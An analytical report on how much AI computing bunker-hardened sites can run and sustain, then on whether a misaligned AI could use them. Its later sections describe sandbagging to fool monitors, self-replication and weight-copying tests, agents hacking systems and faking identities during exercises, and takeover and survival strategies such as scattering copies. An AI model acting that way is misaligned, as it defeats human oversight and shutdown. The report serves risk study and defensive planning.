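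The number of tokens per second depends on two things: how fast the chips can calculate, and how fast they can fetch numbers from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works this out for Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack of 72 accelerators. The model first reads the request, which mostly takes calculation. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to fetch all 500 GB of parameters again. Calculation and fetching can overlap, so the slower of the two sets the pace. For B requests handled together, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the time is:

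t = max(1.5 B, 869 + 0.5 B) milliseconds

A single request takes 0.87 seconds, nearly all of it spent fetching the model's parameters. Processing 869 requests together takes only 1.3 seconds, because they share one fetch. The first copy of a model at a hardened site therefore needs by far the most resources, and running hundreds more takes little extra.

Real machines are slower than this. Epoch compared its formulas with 111 benchmark runs of the previous version of Kimi and found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated calculating speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. After this correction, and assuming the common technique of having a small model draft tokens for the large one to check, a rack produces about 400,000 output tokens per second on short requests. Epoch's totals for the world's GB200 and GB300 racks imply that output per rack falls to about 125,000 tokens per second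 for inputs of 25,000 tokens, and to 10,400 for inputs of 128,000.

If each copy writes 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed Epoch thinks users would accept, the number working at once is:

| Hardware | Total power | 128,000-token inputs | 25,000-token inputs | 8,000-token inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rack | 0.2 MW | 300 | 3,600 | 11,000 |
| 46 racks | 10 MW | 14,000 | 160,000 | 530,000 |
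| All hardened sites, high case | 250 MW | 340,000 | 4.1 million | 13 million |

The column for the longest inputs is the most relevant to AI agents, which repeatedly reread long records of their own work. Its figures may be too pessimistic, because the calculation assumes the model rereads its whole input for every 1,000 tokens of output. Software that keeps the processed text in memory between steps avoids much of that work.

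Separate servers do worse than a rack, because the accelerators in a rack share the work over much faster links. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, measures this with InferenceX, a benchmark that *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes as open source and continuously updated. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (Wing VC, 2026), an investor's article, quotes InferenceX results for DeepSeek R1, a somewhat smaller open-weight model. Each Nvidia B200 processed 941 tokens per second in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack.

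At the lower rate, one server would produce about 7,500 tokens per second, enough for 215 copies. If the benchmark counts input tokens as well, as some do, the server might run a few dozen copies. Speed depends as much on software as on hardware. According to the same article, an AMD chip became 19 times faster at serving one model between February and May 2026 after three changes to an open-source program. A site cut off from the outside could use only the software it had already installed.

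It is hard to say how much useful work this represents. Epoch estimates that Meta employees each used around a million output tokens a day, with inputs of about 25,000 tokens. At that rate, one rack could serve nearly 11,000 people. However, thousands of copies of a model are not equivalent to thousands of skilled staff. Epoch tested six models on real tasks from its own work in November 2026, and none of them, including the two that lead its capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

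### What they could train

Training is a different matter. The time it takes is:

T = C / (n × F × u)

Here C is the number of operations in the training run, n is the number of accelerators, F is the peak speed of each, and u is the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts recent frontier training runs at around 10²⁶ operations. The largest runs use several times that, so 5 × 10²⁶ is a reasonable figure for a leading model.

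An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and needs 1.4 kW in all, about twice its own power rating. A 200 kW site could power 143 of them. At 40% of peak speed, they would take 280 years to complete a run of about 5 × 10^26 operations.

Current chips reduce this by more than half. A GB200 accelerator performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and Epoch believes most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers. Most of the gain comes from the shorter number format, since the newer chip also draws about twice as much power.

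| Site | H100s, 16-bit, 5 × 10²⁶ | GB200s, 8-bit, 5 × 10²⁶ | GB200s, 8-bit, 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kW | 280 years | 120 years | 24 years |
| 10 MW | 5.6 years | 2.4 years | 6 months |

By the same formula, Colossus 2 could finish the larger run in about five days if all of it were used for one model. Combining the hardened sites would not help much, because they are spread across rival countries and have no fast links between them.

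The figures for 10 MW leave out the experiments that precede a final training run. Ostrovsky cites estimates that, at three AI companies, the final run accounts for less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development. A team could skip most of the experiments if it already had a proven recipe, but not if it wanted a better model than any that exists.

Fuel is a stricter limit than time. A run of 2.4 years at 10 MW would burn about 15 million gallons of diesel, 30 times what Cheyenne Mountain stores. Its stored fuel would power 10 MW of current accelerators for about 29 days, enough for 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. That is close to outside estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Running the machines more slowly would not make the fuel last long enough to train a larger model, because each operation uses about the same energy either way.

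A 200 kW site could train a smaller model from scratch, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text, in about four days at the same efficiency. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or 4.8 × 10²² operations for this model. The site could also adapt a large model to a new task by training a small set of added parameters. It usually couldn't retrain all trillion parameters of Kimi K2.6, because that typically takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 16 TB, and the 67 accelerators that 200 kW can power have only 12.5 TB.

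### Fuel and water

How long a site can keep running depends mostly on how much computing it runs. Cheyenne Mountain is a useful example because its stores of diesel and water are large and fairly well documented. The diesel would generate about 7 gigawatt-hours of electricity. For water, the table uses the lowest and highest published figures for the reservoirs. It assumes that the site warms the water by 30°C and has no other way to get rid of heat.

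| Computing load, including cooling | Diesel lasts | Stored water lasts |
|---|---|---|
| One eight-chip server, 24 kW | 33 years on paper | 11 months to 3.8 years |
| 200 kW | 4 years | 6 weeks to 5 months |
| 10 MW | 4 weeks | 20 to 80 hours |

Ventilation, lighting and the site's other computers would shorten all these times. But Epoch says AI data centres typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, which would extend the four weeks at 10 MW to between five and seven weeks.

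A civilian site that follows the 30-day fuel guideline could run for much longer than 30 days if it reduced its load. For example, 30 days of fuel for 10 MW could run a single rack for about four years if the site shut down everything else.

Two problems make the longest times unrealistic. Diesel deteriorates in storage, often within a year or two unless operators treat and filter it. Large engines also run badly at low load, because unburnt fuel collects in the exhaust. A 200 kW load would use 11% of the capacity of one of Cheyenne Mountain's generators. A site that planned to fall back on a few servers would need a small generator for them.

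A 200 kW load would be easy to cool. The spring inside the mountain could carry away nearly four times that much heat, as long as it flowed and the drains stayed open. Evaporating the same flow would remove about 15 MW, enough for the whole complex, but the vapour would need an opening to escape. If the tunnels were blocked, a small computing load could keep running if it had another source of electricity, but a 10 MW load would overheat within days.

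### Failed chips and spare parts

Accelerators fail far more often than most people would expect of solid-state electronics. Meta published the best-known figures in 2024, from 54 days of training its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours. Meta attributed 148 of the stoppages to faulty accelerators and another 72 to their memory. That works out at:

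(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9% of accelerators per year

This figure probably overstates permanent failures, since a restart may clear some faults and training works chips harder than running a lightly used model does. But newer racks run hotter and hold more parts, and the figure leaves out power supplies, pumps and network equipment. About 9% is a sensible planning figure until somebody publishes long-term data for current chips.

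At that rate, a 200 kW site with 64 accelerators would lose about six a year, and a 10 MW site about 300. The 2.4-year training run would lose more than 700 accelerators and stop about every 15 hours.

What a failure costs depends on whether anybody can repair the machines. Suppose the 64 accelerators are in eight servers, and a server stops when any one of its eight fails. The chance that a given server is still working after t years is:

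P = (1 − 0.09)^(8t)

If 9% of accelerators fail each year, the chance that all eight in a server still work is 47% after one year and 10% after three. With eight servers, the chance that at least one still has all eight working is 99% after one year but only 58% after three. If technicians could move working accelerators between servers, they would need only eight of the 64, and it would take about 22 years for the number to fall that low. Other parts would almost certainly fail first.

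Software can work around some failures that technicians would otherwise have to repair. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K2.6 fits on four accelerators, so an eight-accelerator server could keep running it with up to four dead if operators had configured it to do so. Other failures require spare parts. The most useful spares are probably pumps, power supplies, fans, cables and controllers, because losing one pump can stop a whole rack, while losing one accelerator rarely has to.

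### Which tasks need people

A model needs nobody in the room once it is running. Software can restart a crashed program, move work away from a faulty server and load a saved copy. Meta reported that its training run needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days, although technicians were presumably replacing failed parts throughout.

The machinery around the computers needs much more attention. A diesel engine typically needs new oil and filters every 250 to 500 hours. If six engines ran one at a time and switched over automatically, all six would be due for service after two to four months. People also have to clean fuel, clear air filters, top up coolant, find leaks and replace failed parts. Robots could in principle do some of this, but none of the hardened sites is known to use them.

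Without staff, a well-prepared site might keep a few servers running on its own generators for weeks or perhaps months, until something mechanical failed. If the grid survived, the servers could run longer, because the generators would rarely be needed. With a small crew and good stocks of parts, the site could power a 200 kW load for years, and the limit might well be the crew's food or the condition of the diesel. A 10 MW load would use up the fuel in about a month, however many people were there.

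## Whether a misaligned AI could gain use of hardened compute

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. People trying to shut one down might cut off its electricity, disconnect its network or, in the most extreme proposals, use an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) against its computers. A hardened site has its own generators and may withstand the pulse. With a small crew, 200 kilowatts of hardened compute could run hundreds of copies of a large model for years. The danger is hypothetical so far, and most of the evidence about it is indirect.

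### Storing a copy, running it and controlling the site

An AI could be present at a hardened site in several ways, some of which would let it do much more than others. The least dangerous is as a stored copy. A model's parameters are a file, which does nothing until somebody loads it onto a working machine. Kimi K2.6, the open-weight model from the previous section, is about 500 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary disk. A stored copy hardly needs a bunker, because an unplugged disk in a metal box has no long cables to pick up an electromagnetic pulse.

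A running copy needs servers, electricity and cooling, and it can act only through the connections its operators have given it. A model that summarises reports on a closed network might run for years and affect only what its readers believe, though that could matter a great deal if those readers command nuclear weapons.

Controlling the site means deciding who enters, what the computers do and whether the generators run. Much of this control is physical, since anyone who can reach a power cable can disconnect a server, whatever the software on it does. The systems that manage cooling and power are also computers, so an AI could gain partial control through them. A cautious owner would keep them off any network that the AI can reach.

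### Models that the owner installs

A misaligned AI could gain use of a hardened site most easily if the owner installed it. Guards and isolated networks would not prevent this, because authorised staff would bring the file in themselves. The owner would have to believe that the model was safe, but a misaligned model might have passed its tests by hiding what it could do.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied this kind of concealment, which it calls sandbagging. It found that models can deliberately underperform when researchers tell them to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. AISI had not caught any model sandbagging unprompted during tests. That is mildly reassuring, but its detection methods, which worked well on small models, lost accuracy on a larger model doing a more complex task, and a government would most want to install that kind of model.

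Advanced models already run on classified networks. Microsoft announced in May 2024 that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud with no connection to the internet, for use by US intelligence agencies. In June 2025 Anthropic said that agencies at the highest level of US national security were already using Claude Gov, a version of its model for classified work. In February 2026, after Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits on military use, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. These arrangements change quickly, so the models in use by late 2026 may be different.

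A classified network restricts who can connect, but its servers can be in an ordinary building. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had adapted an existing supercomputer in Iowa for the GPT-4 service. OpenAI said its models would run only in the cloud, which suggests large data centres rather than servers inside command posts. Neither company claimed that the machines were at a site protected against nuclear effects. Officers in a bunker could use such a model over fibre-optic cable, but they would lose access if an attack destroyed the cable or the data centre. The more a command post relies on a model, the stronger the reason to keep a copy on site, so this route will probably become more likely with time.

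### Sites that people build or rent for it

An AI might instead get people to provide a protected site. It would need money, a company or individual to act for it, and contractors, who might not know whom they were really working for. At Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks, one 200-kilowatt rack costs about $5 million and 10 megawatts of equipment about $260 million. A successful small business or a fraud could raise $5 million, but spending $260 million would attract the attention of banks, chip sellers and tax authorities.

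Renting would be quicker than building, but operators of commercial bunkers publish little evidence that their facilities could withstand the effects of a nuclear explosion. Building a room to the military EMP standard would require welders, filter suppliers, a testing team and later inspections, each of which would give someone another chance to ask questions.

A bunker also gives little protection against the authorities of the country it is in. In 2019, German police raided a former NATO bunker at Traben-Trarbach and seized servers that its operators had been renting to criminals. An AI whose human helpers owned such a site could be raided in the same way once the police learned about it. If the helpers were a government, there might be nobody else in the country who could intervene, and the AI's position would depend mainly on whether that government kept trusting it.

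### Tests of models that copy themselves

To copy itself into a site without the owner's consent, an AI would have to obtain its own parameters, find machines that could run them, copy them across and keep its access. AISI tests these abilities with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations. Some tasks involve passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing time from a cloud provider. On 11 of the evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

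The models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at copying themselves onto machines and staying there. The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and AISI judged that the models would be unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If each of four steps worked 60% of the time, independently of the others, all four would work 13% of the time.

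An earlier round of the tests shows how much the scoring matters. In 2025 AISI reported that the best of seven models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each. If p is the chance of success in one attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A model that succeeds on only about 7% of attempts has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. It can fail nine times in a test without consequence, but a single failure at a guarded site might set off an alarm.

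Newer models have done better at the later steps. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the non-profit Palisade Research tested whether a model could break into another computer and set up a working copy of a model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 33% of the time, compared with 6% and 0% for the companies' previous generation. In another test, a copy broke into a further machine and copied itself there, and the chain reached three machines. Palisade believes it is the first to show the whole process, including the break-in.

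Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 copied the parameters of Qwen, an open-weight model, rather than their own. Developers normally keep a closed model's parameters where the model cannot read them, so a closed model would have to steal them before it could copy itself. An open-weight model can skip that step because anyone can download its parameters. Qwen3.6, which has only 27 billion parameters, matched GPT-5.4's score while running on one accelerator of a type Nvidia introduced in 2020.

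AI agents have also entered real systems without permission. The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*, a Russian news report based on Reuters, mentions that an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 and that Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber exercise. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to persuade a person to approve malicious code. AISI had allowed the agents to use the internet and disabled some of their safety filters. It found no actual damage.

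These incidents are strong evidence that agents will sometimes attack systems nobody told them to attack. They are much weaker evidence about hardened military sites, because the agents reached their targets over the internet. The false identities are probably the more relevant warning for such a site, since an agent can persuade people without a direct connection to the site's computers.

### Isolated networks, guards and scarce accelerators

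Sensitive military networks typically have no link to the internet, so software can reach them only if someone carries it in or connects the networks by mistake. Stuxnet, sabotage software that experts usually attribute to the United States and Israel, got past this kind of isolation in the late 2000s and reached the controls of Iran's uranium centrifuges. But Stuxnet was only about half a megabyte, and a 500-gigabyte model is a million times larger. Over a link limited to 10 megabits per second, the model would take more than four and a half days to arrive, which would give monitoring systems a good chance to detect it.

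Isolation also confines a model to its site, where it could not coordinate with copies elsewhere, earn money or receive improvements. Copies with the same parameters might still behave alike without communicating, so an owner could not treat two sites that use the same model as independent safeguards.

A copy that got in would then need suitable machines. All the hardened sites in the world may hold between 60 and 8,000 accelerators, by the rough estimate in the previous section. That would slow a large model badly but would be less of an obstacle to a small one. To produce a token, a model with 27 billion parameters at 8 bits each has to fetch about 27 gigabytes from memory. An ordinary server whose memory delivers 500 gigabytes per second could therefore produce at most:

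500 / 27 ≈ 18 tokens per second

That is faster than most people read. The scarcity of accelerators limits how many copies of an AI can run and how large they can be, but it does not prevent an AI from running.

Guards, locked racks and equipment inventories make it hard to add machines unnoticed. Governments also vet the people who work at these sites by checking their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, but they have no equally established way to vet a model. Vetting staff still helps, because an AI trying to get more access than its operators had given it would probably need someone to make a connection, install a machine or ignore a warning.

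The staff can also stop the machines. Even an AI that fully controlled the software would depend on the staff to maintain the generators and pumps and not to open the breakers.

### Whether an AI could do without people

An essay by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applies the same point to the whole world. It responds to a 2022 warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. AI Impacts argues that such an attack would also destroy the AI, because people run the power plants and make the spare parts it needs. GPUs last about five to seven years, and replacing them depends on one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Much of the necessary knowledge is in engineers' heads, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

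AI Impacts considers several objections. An AI might work out how to do all this itself, but it would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. If it tested them first, people would notice it making semiconductors or running its own grid more easily than lying about its goals. It might force or persuade skilled workers to keep working, but there are many of them, spread across the world. An AI might not care about its own survival, but then it would have less reason to seize power, although AI Impacts concedes that some people do commit murder-suicide.

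One reader replied that the essay doesn't try to solve the problem from the AI's point of view and overlooks obvious partial solutions. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long. Others argue that an AI could attack before it had a chip factory, as long as it was confident of building one before its existing machines wore out. They add that the world's stocks of fuel and accelerators would last longer with no other users left.

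Hardened compute would be of little extra use to an AI that killed people with a disease, because tens of millions of unprotected accelerators would still work. A bunker becomes valuable if the disaster also destroys ordinary data centres, as a nuclear war might. Even then, it preserves only a small stock of machines and a few years' fuel at most. To survive longer without people, the AI would need robots far more than a bunker, because the robots would have to find fuel, repair generators and eventually rebuild the chip industry.

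A small surviving copy has better prospects if people survive too. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, notes that an AI might restore its capabilities from backups after an attack. People could also restore it. After a nuclear war, a government with one working model in a bunker would have strong reasons to repair its servers, connect it to other systems and rely on its advice. AI Impacts thinks a small, selected group would be much easier to win over than skilled workers around the world. A bunker crew is such a group. This is the strongest case for thinking that a small copy would be enough, though it depends on people not knowing that the model is misaligned, or not caring.

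A capable AI might also secure its own base before doing anything that revealed its intentions. In Yudkowsky's best-known scenario, the AI acquires its own manufacturing technology before it attacks. Vermeer's worst case likewise assumes an AI that can already function without human maintainers. AI Impacts' reply about detection is strong against an industrial-scale base, since a chip factory would be hard to hide, but weak against a single rack, which needs no more electricity than a small factory and would not stand out in satellite images.

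However, an AI might not choose a bunker at all. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that current models already run in several data centres at once, and many scattered copies can be safer than one protected copy. If each of n copies has a chance q of surviving an attack, the chance that at least one survives is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each copy's chance of survival, q, is only 5%, 100 copies give a 99.4% chance that at least one survives. The copies would not fail independently, because a collapse of the electricity grid would affect many of them together. Even so, an AI that could copy itself freely would gain more from spreading over ordinary machines than from occupying a well-guarded mountain facility whose location every major military knows.

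### Electromagnetic pulse as a last resort against a rogue AI

Vermeer studied what the United States could do if an AI had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. He told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work. He chose three options that might have global reach and that the United States might carry out quickly on its own. One was to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the fast E1 part of the electromagnetic pulse damaged the computers. The others were to shut down the internet and to release specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one.

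A single weapon would not be enough. The field near the ground can reach 50 kilovolts per metre only if the burst is lower than about 100 km. The pulse then covers more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 of them. Vermeer gives the example of an attack on a tenth of the Earth's land, which has a total area of about 150 million square kilometres:

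0.1 × 150,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions

Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 weapons. The attacker would also have to space out the explosions, because each one ionises the air and weakens the next pulse until the air recovers. Nobody knows how long the interval would need to be. An attack on a list of known data centres would need fewer weapons.

Vermeer concludes that the plan would make sense only if four assumptions were true:

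- The pulse would have to do enough damage to the computers. He considers this highly uncertain and probably impossible to settle without setting off a real pulse.
- The United States would need enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them.
- The attack would have to harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to fight back.
- Other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating, although the attack would look exactly like a nuclear first strike.

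He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold. If people knew where the AI was running, they could cut the power to those data centres with far less harm.

Hardening would undermine the first assumption. By the figures Vermeer uses, a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field tenfold, from 50 kilovolts per metre to 5. A shield that met the military standard's 80-decibel level would cut it 10,000-fold. To get 5 kilovolts per metre inside that shield, the field outside would have to be a thousand times stronger than the 50-kilovolt peak. A larger bomb could not produce that, because the field from a high-altitude burst levels off near 50 kilovolts per metre however large the yield. Badly protected cables could still let the pulse in, but a site that had recently passed a full test would probably keep computing.

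The third assumption would be weakened more. Vermeer warns that if the AI could recover from shielded machines or backups, people would have crippled the electricity, communications and computers they needed to fight it. Even one hardened copy might therefore mean that a pulse used as a last resort helped the AI. But the outcome depends more on who controls the hardened sites when the pulse arrives than on how many exist. If people whom governments could trust held them, governments would keep some computing after a pulse while the AI lost most of its own.

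In practice, a hardened site's location would limit the danger. A government that knew an AI was running in its own bunker could send people to disconnect the power. A site in a hostile country would be harder to shut down, but a high-altitude pulse would be one of the least effective weapons against it. An accurate warhead could block its tunnels and sever its cables, at the risk of nuclear war. Hardening would cause the most trouble if nobody knew where a copy of the AI was, and small sites are the easiest to hide.

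Shutting down the internet would not turn off a copy of the AI at an isolated site, though it would help to keep the copy there. Vermeer doubts that anyone could shut down the whole network. The directory that translates website names into addresses depends on 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States, and most lookups would fail about a day after all 12 stopped. But an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. The physical network also has more than 600 undersea cables, active or planned, as well as satellites and private links. Programs sent to hunt the AI could not reach an isolated site over the internet either, so somebody would have to carry them in.

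Vermeer's main conclusion is that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably and that governments should plan before a crisis and try to prevent one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US National Security Council's most senior committee during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants also stressed advance planning, as well as resilience. As part of such planning, a hardened site could keep a manual way to cut power to its AI servers without shutting down the communications it exists to protect.

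### Exposed data centres as a deterrent

Hardening AI data centres might also make governments less cautious. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the vulnerability of data centres helps keep the peace. They reason that a state racing to build an AI far beyond human ability would threaten its rivals whether it succeeded or lost control of the AI. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, first through spying and hidden interference, then through open cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing the data centres. Knowing this, states would hesitate to race.

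"Superintelligence Strategy" describes countries deterring each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. The threat would also restrain misaligned AI, because other countries could disable a project that its own government had failed to control. Hardening would weaken that safeguard, because a facility built to withstand a rival's missiles would also protect an AI that had escaped its owner's control.

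Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states could escape the threat by building underground. They estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. A buried supercomputer would be hard to cool and even harder to expand. Rivals could recruit insiders, hack the computers, sabotage the site during the years of construction or threaten something else the state valued.

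The argument about time and cooling is stronger than the argument about cost. At around $40 billion per gigawatt, a 5-gigawatt project would cost $200 billion above ground, and burying it might add only 6 or 7%. A government that believed its survival was at stake could pay that, but it would find it harder to accept a delay of several years, during which its rivals could keep adding faster chips on the surface.

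Critics reply that a government whose data centres were under threat of attack would harden or hide them. Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They compare hardened data centres to missile defences, which the United States and the Soviet Union limited by treaty in 1972 because each feared that the other would feel safe enough to strike first. They propose formal understandings not to fortify AI data centres, which would be unnecessary if hardening were impractical, and warn that rumours alone could create fear.

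Events since then give the critics some support. After the attacks of 2026, the United Arab Emirates and Russia both looked into underground data centres, though neither was trying to protect a race for superior AI. Most of their measures would not withstand a nuclear explosion, but they would not need to, because the deterrence theory relies mainly on cyberattacks and conventional strikes.

Hidden sites may be a more serious problem for the theory than hardened ones. A government could plausibly conceal a few sites of 10 to 50 megawatts. By the formula in the previous section, 50 megawatts of current accelerators could complete a leading model's training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about six months, if the developers already had a proven training recipe. A secret site could also store the latest copy of a model from a larger project on the surface. If rivals destroyed the main data centre,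 the project could resume from that copy once it obtained new machines.

The largest AI projects are not yet hardened. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has roughly 70 times the computing power of 8,000 accelerators, the upper estimate of what all hardened sites now hold. An understanding not to harden computing sites would be easiest to check at sites as large as Colossus 2, because their power lines and waste heat are hard to hide. It would have to exempt command posts such as Cheyenne Mountain, which governments will not give up. These could hold enough accelerators to run an advanced model, but not enough to train the next one quickly.
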